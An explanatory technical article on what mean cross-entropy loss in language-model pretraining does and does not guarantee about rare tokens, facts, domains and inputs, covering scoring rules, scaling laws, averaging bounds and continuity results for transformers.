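# Mean cross-entropy in language model pretraining and performance on rare cases

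## What pretraining minimises and why

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as models of this kind. In the first stage of making them, called pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous corpus of web pages, books and code and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the text that actually came next. This lowers the mean cross-entropy, which is the average over the corpus of a penalty on each prediction. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

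Mean cross-entropy is the average negative log of the probability a model assigns to the true continuation. If the model fails on one input in a million, this average hardly changes. But the penalty grows without limit as that probability nears zero, so a few terrible predictions can make up a large part of the average. How much a low average tells us about unusual facts, tasks and requests depends on the balance between these two effects.

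### The loss on one token and on a whole text

Models read and predict text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at ten thousand to a hundred thousand items. All the tokens before the one in question are its context. For a given context the network computes one number per vocabulary item, its logit, by taking the inner product of a vector that summarises the context and a vector that belongs to the item. Logits can be any real numbers, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit $z_v$ and divides by the sum over the vocabulary:

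$$P(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Exponentials are positive, so every token gets a probability above zero, though that probability can be arbitrarily small.

The per-token loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Its unit is the nat. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61, and certainty costs nothing. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the mean cross-entropy is

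$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Take the sentence "Her dog's name is Biscuit", and suppose a model gives its six tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Her | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| dog | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| 's | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| name | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| is | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Biscuit | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The losses add up to 20.72, so the mean is 3.45 nats per token. Researchers also often report perplexity, the exponential of the mean, which is 31.6 here. The model did roughly as well as it would have by giving equal probability to 32 tokens at every step.

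The token "Biscuit" is one of six but accounts for a third of the total loss. Doubling its probability from 0.001 to 0.002 would reduce the loss by 0.69 nats, exactly as much as raising the probability of "is" from 0.5 to 1, because the reduction depends only on the ratio of the new probability to the old. If the model had assigned "Biscuit" a probability of one in a million, with every other prediction unchanged, the mean loss would have risen from 3.45 to 4.61 nats and the perplexity from 32 to 100.

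Real text behaves in much the same way. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) shows the loss on each token of the phrase "inspired by the prints in one of Melquíades' books", from Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. Four of the thirteen tokens ("inspired", "prints", "one" and "Mel", the start of the name) account for 91 per cent of the loss, and most of the others contribute almost nothing.

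### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Nobody could have been sure of "Biscuit". Even a predictor with perfect knowledge of how people write would have had to spread its probability over many dog names, and it would have paid for doing so. In general the expected loss has two parts. Write $p_x$ for the true distribution of the next token after context $x$, and $q_x$ for the model's. Then

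$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\, H(p_x)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q_x)}_{\text{excess}}$$

Here $H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$ is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the next token really is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

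Suppose a text records fair coin tosses. A perfect predictor assigns probability 0.5 to each outcome and has a loss of 0.69 nats per toss. A model that assigns 0.9 to heads has a loss of 0.11 when the coin lands heads and 2.30 when it lands tails. Its average loss is 1.20, of which 0.69 is irreducible and 0.51 is excess. Yet whenever the coin lands heads, this model has a lower loss than the perfect predictor. Excess loss is a property of averages, so a single token's loss can't be split into irreducible and excess parts by looking at the token.

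A context of more than a few dozen words nearly always occurs only once in a corpus, with one continuation, so the true distribution $p_x$ can't be observed directly and only the sum of the irreducible loss and the excess can be measured. Researchers therefore estimate the irreducible part by tracking how the loss falls as models grow and extrapolating to where it would stop. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates it at 0.317 nats per byte for web text from August 2026, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334, and names this uncertainty as the most important limitation of its results. The paper's tables imply a total loss of about 0.49 nats per byte for Pythia-12B, an openly released model with 12 billion parameters, so the excess could be anywhere from about a third of that loss to nearly half.

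The answer also depends on which curve one extrapolates. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares two formulas fitted to the same kind of data. The better-known one, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, has a constant term that came out well above zero. The other, Farseer, allows the limit to be zero, and its fitted limit was close to zero. Estimating the entropy of language directly is no easier. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) recounts that such estimates converge extremely slowly as the sample of text grows.

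The irreducible part of the loss also depends on context length. Entropy is a property of the text, not of the model, but *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that it falls as the context gets longer, because extra context can only reduce uncertainty on average. In the García Márquez phrase, Melquíades had last been mentioned ten thousand tokens earlier. That mention was outside the window of a model with an eight-thousand-token context, whose loss on the four tokens of his name was 5.5 nats, compared with 3.8 for a model with a thirty-two-thousand-token context. Some of the loss that was irreducible with the shorter window was therefore due to missing context.

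Uncertainty about tokens also need not be uncertainty about anything important. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives the example of a programming task with a complete specification. Many programs satisfy it, with different variable names and layouts, so the entropy of the token sequence is positive even though the specification fully determines whether a program is correct. A perfect predictor would still have a positive loss on this task, even if all its programs worked.

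### How averaging sets the weights

Group the corpus in any way you like, by topic, say, or by language. If group $g$ supplies a share $w_g$ of the tokens and has a mean loss $L_g$, then

$$L = \sum_g w_g L_g$$

Aboulalaâ states that fitting the distribution of whole texts is the same as fitting every next-token distribution at once, with each weighted by the frequency of its context. Training therefore gives more weight to common contexts than to rare ones.

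If a field of law supplies one token in a thousand and the model's loss on it rises from 2 nats to 5, its predictions there become much worse, but the overall mean rises by only 0.003 nats. Rare failures can still affect the mean noticeably if the model gives the correct tokens extremely low probabilities. Pythia-12B's loss on the August 2026 text is roughly 2.3 nats per token. If a model with that mean loss gave one token in a hundred a probability of one in a billion, those tokens would contribute 0.21 nats, almost a tenth of the total. However, the mean is much more sensitive to how often a failure occurs than to how bad it is. Making a failure a thousand times rarer divides its contribution by a thousand, while making the correct token's probability a thousand times lower adds only 6.9 nats to its loss. A wrong answer also need not have a high loss. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right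 from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer's wrong output in a bit-copying task can have an average loss close to zero.

Other averages would weight the tokens differently. In a corpus made up of a 10,000-token report and a 100-token note, the report has 99 per cent of the weight in the per-token mean. Averaging within each document first and then across documents would give each half the weight, so a token in the note would count a hundred times as much as one in the report. This choice doesn't usually arise in pretraining. As Aboulalaâ describes it, developers join the documents into one long stream and cut it into blocks of equal length, such as 4,096 tokens. Because the blocks are equal in length, averaging over them gives the per-token mean.

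Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ between model families, so the same passage yields different numbers of predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues scored three groups of models on one set of 96 texts, with slightly different cut-off points. The Pythia tokeniser averaged 4.70 bytes per token, the Qwen tokeniser 4.79 and the Delphi tokeniser 4.92. Three models with the same loss of 0.5 nats per byte would thus report 2.35, 2.40 and 2.46 nats per token, and the last would look worst only because its tokens are longer. Dividing the total loss by bytes removes this distortion. It does not change what a given model learns, because for a fixed corpus and tokeniser it only rescales the total by a constant. Changing which tokens training prioritises would require multiplying each token's loss by the token's length, so that "Biscuit" counted for seven letters and "is" for two.

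### Why developers use this objective

Other penalties on bad predictions are possible, but much of the reason for using this one comes from the chain rule of probability, which states that the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The six probabilities in the table multiply to exactly one in a billion. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total loss of 20.72 nats is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the whole sentence. Minimising the mean cross-entropy of next-token predictions therefore means choosing the parameters that make the whole documents in the corpus most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

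The distribution that minimises cross-entropy on the training corpus is the corpus itself, a lookup table that gives every new text a probability of zero. Neural networks avoid this because, as Aboulalaâ explains, they map contexts with similar continuations to similar vectors, so what they learn in one context carries over to contexts that the corpus never contained. To test whether a model generalises in this way, researchers judge it by its loss on text that they kept out of training.

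The loss also gives a forecaster no reason to misreport. A scoring rule assigns a number to a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. They maximise the score, but most recent work reverses the sign and minimises the result as a loss, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes. Suppose a word comes next in 70 per cent of cases and a model gives it probability $q$. The expected log loss is $-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. If the penalty were instead $1 - q$ when the word appears and $q$ when it doesn't, its expected value would be $0.7 - 0.4q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$. Under log loss, misstating the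 distribution raises the expected loss by the KL divergence, the excess loss described earlier.

Many scoring rules are strictly proper, including the squared-error rule used in weather forecasting. The log loss is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) reports that, with more than two possible outcomes, the logarithm is the only strictly proper rule with this property, up to rescaling. Locality is nearly indispensable for language, because a squared-error score for a whole text would need the probabilities of all the texts that were not written, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids this problem by applying other rules one token at a time.

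The choice of proper scoring rule matters for rare events. All proper rules have the same optimum, but, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* points out, they can rank imperfect forecasters differently, and every actual model is imperfect. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 per cent, and one forecaster says 3 per cent while another says 0.01 per cent. Squared error favours the second forecaster, whose forecast is closer to 1 per cent. Log loss favours the first, whose expected loss is 0.009 nats above the minimum, compared with 0.036 for the second. Among the usual proper rules, the logarithm therefore penalises a model comparatively heavily for giving almost no probability to events that sometimes happen.

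Data compression provides another reason to minimise mean cross-entropy. A well-designed code can store an outcome of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where one bit is 0.69 nats. Someone with the example model could therefore send "Her dog's name is Biscuit" in about 30 bits, compared with 200 for plain text. The mean cross-entropy is the average length of the compressed corpus per token, and the excess loss is the part of that length due to the model's errors. On this view, the value of learning any regularity in the text, whether of spelling, grammar or fact, is proportional to the number of bits it saves.

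Mean cross-entropy is also practical to optimise. Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Computing the gradient over the full corpus before each step would be far too slow. Because the loss is an average over examples, however, the gradient on a small random batch is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient, meaning that the two are equal in expectation. An objective that took the maximum over groups would have no such simple estimate. The batch estimate can still be imprecise. If a kind of case makes up one token in a million and a batch holds a million tokens, over a third of the batches will contain no instance of it, so training updates the parameters on that case only intermittently. Unbiased estimates also do not guarantee that training finds the best possible parameters, because the loss surface has many local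 minima.

None of these reasons would have led anyone to predict the last one, which is a finding: the loss falls smoothly as models grow. The usual description is a power law,

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\eta}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $E$ the irreducible loss, and $A$ and $\eta$ constants that researchers fit. The families in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues have exponents between 0.16 and 0.31, which means that a model ten times larger keeps between 49 and 69 per cent of the excess loss. Developers rely on such curves when they divide a budget between model size and data, or when they forecast an expensive run from cheap ones.

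Researchers dispute how far the regularity extends. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that very large models improve more slowly than the law predicts. They argue that this is because only one component of the cross-entropy follows a power law, the entropy of the correct token's rank in the model's ordering of the vocabulary. Across 32 models, this component fit a power law somewhat better than the plain loss did, with the fit accounting for 86 per cent of the variation on Wikipedia text compared with 84 per cent. That difference is small, and a positive floor $E$ would by itself make improvement slower than a law without a floor predicts. Less controversially, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) observes that clear laws exist only for the loss on held-out text from the same fixed distribution as the training data. The average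 loss is a poorer guide to performance on particular tasks, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that it discards information contained in the separate token probabilities.

### The argument that the remaining gains lie in rare cases

The smooth decline in loss does not show what a model learns as the loss falls. Gwern Branwen gives an influential account of this in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. At the start of training, a uniform guess over bytes gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers this to about 5, learning spelling and punctuation to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense.

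After that, each gain is small and hard to achieve. Branwen compares "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things" with the same sentence using "she". Any reader notices the difference, yet always getting such pronouns right rather than guessing at random lowers a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, since a random guess between two words adds one bit and these pronouns occur less than once in fifty characters. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or what happens to ice cream in a freezer, lowers it far less. Branwen argues that once a model has learned the common patterns, it can reduce its loss further only by improving predictions like these, which takes something like understanding. Branwen's phrase for this is "the last bits are deepest". *How scaling changes model behavior*, from the newsletter Interconnects, makes a related point about model use, that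 the last few tokens a model gets wrong may determine whether it solves a hard problem.

A small calculation shows how this fits with the scaling curves. Suppose that text contains many separate patterns, that the $k$-th most common occurs with frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, and that learning a pattern reduces the loss by a fixed amount each time the pattern occurs. A model that has learned the $n$ most common patterns still has excess loss from all the others. This excess loss shrinks as a power law, in proportion to $n^{-a}$. If bigger models learn more patterns, the additional ones must be rarer. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) argues along these lines that scaling laws reflect a power-law distribution of ever rarer features in natural data more than anything special about neural networks.

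Measurements by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also support this. They compared copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting point, and sorted tokens by the uncertainty of a fixed reference model's predictions. Disagreement between the copies shrank with model size at every level of difficulty, but most slowly on the difficult tokens, which therefore made up a growing share of the remaining disagreement. This evidence is indirect because disagreement between copies captures only part of the excess loss.

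The argument assumes, among other things, that the remaining loss is excess and not noise. Branwen bases this on a comparison with people. He takes human performance to be about 0.7 bits per character and treats any model loss above that as learnable. But such a threshold doesn't carry over from one corpus to another. The tables of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues imply about 0.64 bits per byte for Qwen2.5-7B, a modest open model, on the August 2026 web text, and in English a byte is nearly always a character. This doesn't show that the model has matched human readers, because the human figure comes from different texts and a different method.

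The argument also requires that no easier ways to reduce the loss are left. A model may keep improving slightly on each of the very common tokens, or memorising more names and stock phrases, and a thousandth of a nat gained that way lowers the mean as much as one gained by reasoning. One of Branwen's reasons for doubt is that a model might go on learning surface facts without ever learning anything deeper. He also concedes that there may be too few instances of really rare problems for a model to do better than memorise the answers. The argument is therefore strongest for problems of middling frequency, which resemble one another enough for a general method to help, and weakest for the rarest problems.

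Lower loss does not guarantee better behaviour. According to *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), a predictor whose parameters encode a correct answer will produce it only if it is among the likely continuations of the prompt. If most people who write about a subject get it wrong, a perfect predictor of their writing will usually get it wrong too.

A model therefore cannot come close to the irreducible loss while failing on everything unusual. But a particular drop in the loss may have come from common cases, or from unusual cases that nobody cares about.

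### What "rare" can mean

"Rare cases" has so far covered several different things, which the literature often runs together.

| Sense | What is scarce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | A vocabulary item, in the training data | The letter "í" in English text |
| Rare fact or task | A piece of information or a kind of problem, in the training data | A village doctor's year of birth; addition in base 7 |
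| Small domain | A whole type of text, as a share of the training data | Chemical formulas; a language with few web pages |
| Rare input in use | A kind of request, among all those that users send | A question about a drug that hardly anyone takes |

Something can be rare in one sense and common in another. "The doctor was born in 1907" may state a fact that occurs once in the corpus, though every token in it is common. A small domain may have a tiny vocabulary in which every word appears thousands of times. Frequency in use also has no fixed relation to frequency in training. Chess games are plentiful on the web, but few people ask an assistant to continue one. A hospital might use a model for many discharge letters of the same kind every day, although the training data contained almost none. If such letters make up 0.01 per cent of the training tokens and 5 per cent of the hospital's requests,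 the pretraining average gives them one five-hundredth of the weight they have in the hospital's work.

A hard token is a single occurrence with a high loss, however common the word is. In the García Márquez phrase, the model's loss was 4.54 nats on "one", which is among the most common words in English, because many other words could have stood in its place. Its loss on the uncommon letter "í" was less than 0.01 nats, because hardly anything else could follow "Melqu".

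High loss can come from the model's ignorance or from real uncertainty about what comes next in the text, and the loss alone doesn't distinguish the two. "Biscuit" had a loss of 6.91 nats, the highest of any token in its sentence, but if about one dog in a thousand has that name, then 0.001 was the right probability and the excess loss at that position is zero. The choice of name also has no important consequences. If the story mentioned the dog again two pages later and the model still gave "Biscuit" a probability of 0.001, the high loss would reflect a failure of the model, because the name would already be in the context. Helm and colleagues use a test of roughly this kind, comparing the loss under a short context with the loss under a long one. With the longer context, the loss on the first piece of Melquíades' name fell by more than a nat, while the loss on "one" stayed about the same.

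## What a low average loss guarantees about rare cases

### How much excess loss can sit in one group

Suppose a developer knew that a model's mean excess loss was $d$ nats per token. For any single context the expected excess is a KL divergence and so never negative, which means that good predictions in one place can't cancel bad ones elsewhere. If a share $s$ of contexts each had an excess of $t$ or more, those contexts alone would add at least $st$ to the mean. Likewise, a group of contexts with total share $e$ adds $e$ times its own mean excess, $d_e$. Neither amount can be larger than $d$, so

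$$s \le \frac{d}{t}, \qquad d_e \le \frac{d}{e}$$

With $d = 0.05$, at most 5 per cent of contexts can have an excess of 1 nat or more, and the median excess can't be above 0.1. This guarantees a low excess on most of the corpus, but for a group with a share of one in a million, the limit on the mean excess is 50,000 nats. That limit is uninformative, because uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has an excess of at most 10.8 nats. A group must make up about half a per cent of the corpus before the bound even excludes uniform guessing. The figure of 0.05 nats is also optimistic. On the estimates given earlier, Pythia-12B has an excess of 0.7 to 1.1 nats per token on recent web text, which raises the threshold to a share of 7 to 10 per cent for that model.

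The same division by $e$ weakens more elaborate guarantees. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, study classification tasks that can be recast as sentence completion. For instance, to judge whether a film review is favourable, one can add "This movie is" to the end and compare the probabilities of "good" and "bad". They prove that if a model's excess loss is $d$, a linear classifier built on its predictions falls short of one built on the true word probabilities by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{d}$. This bound applies when the task's inputs resemble the corpus as a whole. If the inputs make up only a share $e$ of the corpus, their own excess loss may be as high as $d/e$, and the bound grows to a multiple of $\sqrt{d/e}$, which is a thousand times larger when $e$ is one in a million.

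Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, derives a bound of the same form for rare tokens. The theorem shows that a model that predicts accurately places the vectors of two tokens close together when the tokens occur in similar contexts. The proof splits the excess loss by token instead of by context, weighting each token's part by its frequency. This gives an error term of $\sqrt{d/p}$, where $p$ is the frequency of the rarer token. The difference between the two tokens' contexts is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, so with $d = 0.05$ the bound is informative only for tokens that each make up more than 5 per cent of all text, and hardly any do. Wang accepts that the distances may be wrong for rare tokens, since there is too little information to compare them.

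### Two changes that hardly move the mean

Suppose 99.9 per cent of tokens have an excess loss of 0.02 nats and the other 0.1 per cent have an excess of 3 nats. The mean excess is then 0.023 nats. If each rare token was the only correct continuation, an excess of 3 nats means that the model gave it a probability of 5 per cent. Halving that excess to 1.5 nats would raise the probability to 22 per cent, a large improvement on those tokens, but would lower the mean by only 0.0015 nats. Cutting the excess on the common tokens from 0.02 to 0.0185 nats would lower the mean by the same amount, while raising a typical probability only from 98.0 to 98.2 per cent. Nobody could tell from the mean alone which of the two changes had happened.

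In a 2,000-token solution to a problem, one token, perhaps a minus sign, can decide whether the answer is right. If the probability of that token falls from 0.99 to 0.5, its loss rises by 0.68 nats and the mean over the solution rises by about 0.0003. A model that samples its output would then get the sign wrong half the time instead of once in a hundred. Reducing all 2,000 probabilities by 0.03 per cent of their values would raise the mean by about the same amount, but readers would not notice any difference in the output.

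Small errors also accumulate when a model writes at length. KL divergence adds up over a sequence, so a model with an excess loss of $d$ per token has a divergence of $Td$ over $T$ tokens. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses Pinsker's inequality to derive a limit on how far any bounded property of generated text can differ from its value in real text. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the text contains a contradiction, the two frequencies can differ by at most $\sqrt{Td/2}$. With $d = 0.05$, this limit reaches 1 at forty tokens, so it excludes nothing from that length on.

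Braverman and colleagues also measured how uncertainty drifts as trained models generate text. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, but as it continued its own output, its uncertainty rose to the equivalent of choosing among 61.2 equally likely words. For another transformer, the figure rose from 28.1 to 34.7. A likely reason is that the average loss is measured on contexts people wrote, whereas a model generating text soon conditions on its own mistakes, which may be very rare in the corpus. Because these mistakes accumulate, the average loss also does not settle whether a correct but unusual answer keeps enough probability for repeated sampling to find it.

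### How the logarithm punishes neglect

The average alone allows a model's excess loss to fall on any cases. But because the log loss has no upper limit, training on it discourages a model from giving almost no probability to anything that occurs in the data. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to data that fall into separate clusters. Minimising the KL divergence produced a broad curve that covered all the data and the empty space between the clusters. Minimising either of two other measures of distance produced a narrow curve that fitted one cluster well and ignored other parts of the data.

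Training gradients show the same pressure. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $q$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit is $q - 1$. Its magnitude is 0.01 when the probability is 0.99 and close to 1 when the probability is near zero. If a rare kind of case makes up 0.1 per cent of tokens and the model gives the correct tokens probabilities near zero, these derivatives add up to about as much as those from 10 per cent of tokens at 0.99. This helps to explain why models learn rare regularities after common ones. But the magnitude can't exceed 1, so if the correct token's probability drops from one in a thousand to one in a billion, its loss triples while the derivative hardly changes.

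A model can also avoid extreme penalties on rare cases without learning anything about them, by mixing its predictions with uniform guessing. If the uniform part covers 50,000 tokens and has a weight of 0.001, the loss on any token rises by at most about 0.001 nats and never exceeds about 17.7 nats. Braverman and colleagues use a mixture of this kind, over whole texts, to keep arbitrarily small probabilities out of their proofs.

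The opposite error, giving probability to things that never happen, adds little to the average loss. Theis and colleagues describe an image model that samples from a good model 1 per cent of the time and produces noise otherwise. On any real image, its probability is at least a hundredth of the good model's, so its loss is at most $\ln 100 = 4.61$ nats higher. For a language model built the same way, the increase on a text of 2,000 tokens would be at most 0.0023 nats per token, although 99 of every 100 texts it wrote from scratch would be gibberish. Given a page of ordinary prose to continue, the mixture would behave almost exactly like the good model, because the noise is very unlikely to have produced that page. Its low average loss is therefore informative about how it behaves in contexts like those in the corpus, but not about what it writes from scratch.

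### Inputs that never occur in the data

A case that makes up none of the data adds nothing to the mean loss, however badly the model handles it. Saunshi and colleagues state that the true next-word distribution uniquely minimises the cross-entropy only for contexts that can occur in the corpus. For any other context, every prediction results in the same mean loss.

*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy language in which every sentence is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. Sentences therefore obey two rules: the counts match, and an "a" never comes after a "b". A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule and so has a probability of zero, but a model can still follow the first rule by evening up the counts. A transformer trained on the language did so for 43.7 per cent of eight-letter prompts of this sort, averaged over 20 runs, while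 an untrained network never did. The researchers then trained two more models with an additional loss term, one on helpful examples and one on poisoned ones. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but followed the counting rule at very different rates.

Few prompts have a probability of exactly zero in natural language, so Reizinger and colleagues also consider prompts that are merely very improbable. Their example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples given in the prompt. In an idealised setting where the true distribution has this ability, they prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and a long enough prompt, some other distribution gives the wrong answer while staying within $\varepsilon$ of the true one in KL divergence. Any particular prompt with many examples is so improbable that a model's response to it, whatever it is, barely affects the average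 loss. The bound $d/e$ applies here too, with $e$ shrinking as the prompt grows.

Actual transformers do learn in context, and the one in the toy experiment followed the counting rule far more often than an untrained network did. Because neither behaviour on such prompts lowers the loss, Reizinger and colleagues attribute both to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training procedure to favour some solutions over others. A model may therefore perform well on unseen inputs even though its low loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

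### Why a confident copier must fail somewhere

The results above show that a model can have a low loss and still fail. Veličković and colleagues prove that every model of a certain class fails on some input if it is confident enough on another. In their copying task, a model receives a string of zeros and ones, followed by a stop symbol, and must reproduce the string exactly.

The proof relies on a theorem in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) about transformers with compact position embeddings. A position embedding encodes where each token is in the input, and it is compact if its values stay within fixed bounds however long the input becomes. The common sinusoidal and rotary schemes are compact. Attention in such a network takes a weighted average over the tokens so far, and the bounds prevent any single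 token from receiving much of the weight in a long input. So for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a share $\delta$, which depends only on the model and $\varepsilon$, such that changing at most a share $\delta$ of the tokens, other than the last, changes the output probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$.

Now assume that the model can copy the first $N$ bits of some endless string, for every $N$, and that it gives each correct bit a probability above $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$. Assume also greedy decoding, which means that the model always outputs the more probable symbol. The argument then has three steps:

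1. Choose $N$ larger than $1/\delta$ and flip one bit of the string. The changed share is $1/N$, which is below $\delta$.
2. The output probabilities move by at most $\varepsilon$, so every bit of the original string still has a probability above one half. The model outputs the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong.
3. One wrong bit adds a single large loss to the total, and the mean divides it by $N$. As $N$ grows, the mean loss on the flipped string approaches the mean loss on the original.

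If the model is almost certain that each bit matches the original, its mean loss on a long string can be close to zero even though it gets the flipped bit wrong. For example, if it gives the flipped bit a probability of one in a million, that bit adds about 0.0014 nats per token to the mean loss on a string of 10,000 bits.

Greedy decoding simplifies the argument but isn't essential to it. If the model errs on each bit with probability at most $\gamma$, its chance of making any error in $N$ bits is at most $N\gamma$. When $N\gamma$ is small and the string is long enough, a model that samples will also most likely output the original string, whichever of the two strings it received. When $N\gamma$ is large, it can't reliably copy even the original. The strings between these cases are too short for the theorem to apply, and Veličković and colleagues draw no conclusion about them.

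According to a corollary about training, as the loss on the original string goes to zero, so does the gradient of the mean loss on the flipped one, which is taken to mean that the model can't learn both. In the proof, the prediction error vanishes at every position, but this can't be true at the flipped bit, where the model prefers the wrong symbol. The limit still holds because that one error is bounded and is divided by $N$. But a gradient that vanishes because of this division is a weaker obstacle than it sounds. Pretraining batches contain a fixed number of tokens, so a mispredicted token has the same weight in a long sequence as in a short one. The real obstacle is continuity, since a network that barely reacts to the flipped bit has little to learn from.

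To test the theory, Veličković and colleagues compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one. They used Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and a small transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits. In both models, the output probabilities for the two strings became more similar as the strings grew longer. The probability of copying the all-zero string stayed high for most lengths, the probability of copying the string ending in a one collapsed, and the two mean losses converged. The Gemma results showed only a noisy trend, partly because the model counts poorly and sometimes tried to end its answer early. A single exception is also unusually hard to notice in a string of identical symbols.

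### How far this reaches beyond copying

Continuity matters wherever a small part of a long input should change the answer. Pasten and colleagues tested a more practical case using 100 Python functions, each in a correct version and a version with a syntax error created by changing one token. The prompt contained two worked examples and asked whether the last function would compile. Most models gave the same answer to both versions most of the time. Llama 3 8B gave different answers in 21 per cent of cases, and phi-4, a model trained heavily on code, never did. Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models gave different answers more often.

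These were fairly small open models that had to answer with their next token. The theorem still applies if a model first writes out a fixed number of reasoning steps, but not if the number of steps grows with the input. It also doesn't cover designs that sharpen attention as the input gets longer. Pasten and colleagues found that adding such sharpening made a model much more sensitive to small changes.

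The theorem doesn't give a value for $\delta$, so it doesn't establish how long an input must be before failures become unavoidable, and that length may exceed a model's context window. Beyond that length, for each string the model copies with the required margin, it gets the same string with its last bit flipped wrong. The model can therefore copy at most half of all strings of any given length with that margin. Whether these failures are rare in practice depends on which strings people submit.

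Little of this applies to rare facts or small domains. A question about a village doctor's year of birth can be short, and if a model gets it wrong, the more likely cause is that the corpus mentioned the doctor once or never. The point about averaging does generalise, because one decisive error in a long answer has a small effect on the mean in any model, with any position embedding, as the minus sign example showed.

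### Confidence and accuracy

Averaging is not the only reason why a lower loss can go with more mistakes. Veličković and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions that a model answers correctly in a share $a$ of cases, always with the same confidence $1-\gamma$. Its mean loss is

$$L = -a \ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln \gamma$$

A model that is right 90 per cent of the time but always 99.9 per cent confident has a loss of 0.692. Tossing a coin and being 50 per cent confident in the result gives almost the same loss, 0.693. A model that is right only 70 per cent of the time, but is always 70 per cent confident, has a lower loss than either, at 0.611.

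Setting the losses of two models equal gives the accuracy that the more confident model needs to avoid a higher loss. This accuracy approaches 100 per cent as confidence approaches certainty. A hesitant model, however, can become more confident and less accurate without increasing its loss. For example, a model with 90 per cent accuracy and 60 per cent confidence has a loss of 0.551. If its confidence rises to 80 per cent, its accuracy can fall to about 76 per cent before the loss rises.

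Whether this is a defect depends on how the model is used. The model that is wrong a hundred times as often as its stated probabilities imply is a poor choice for anyone who relies on those probabilities. If only the top answer counts, that model is the best of the three, and lowering its confidence to 90 per cent would alone reduce its loss to 0.325.

The conflict between low loss and accuracy matters most on unfamiliar inputs. Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) on strings of up to 16 bits, saving a copy of the model every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, copies with lower loss tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so copies with higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate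 copy had one of the highest losses and was also among the most confident, so its mistakes added a lot to its loss.

### What is possible and what is typical

All of these theorems describe what can happen when the average loss is low. A model could concentrate all its excess loss in one rare group and reach the limit $d/e$, but the theorems give no reason to think that training produces such a model. Similarly, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes two models whose predictions are close in KL divergence but whose internal representations are very different. Both models were constructed to have these properties, so they give no reason to think that training produces such pairs.

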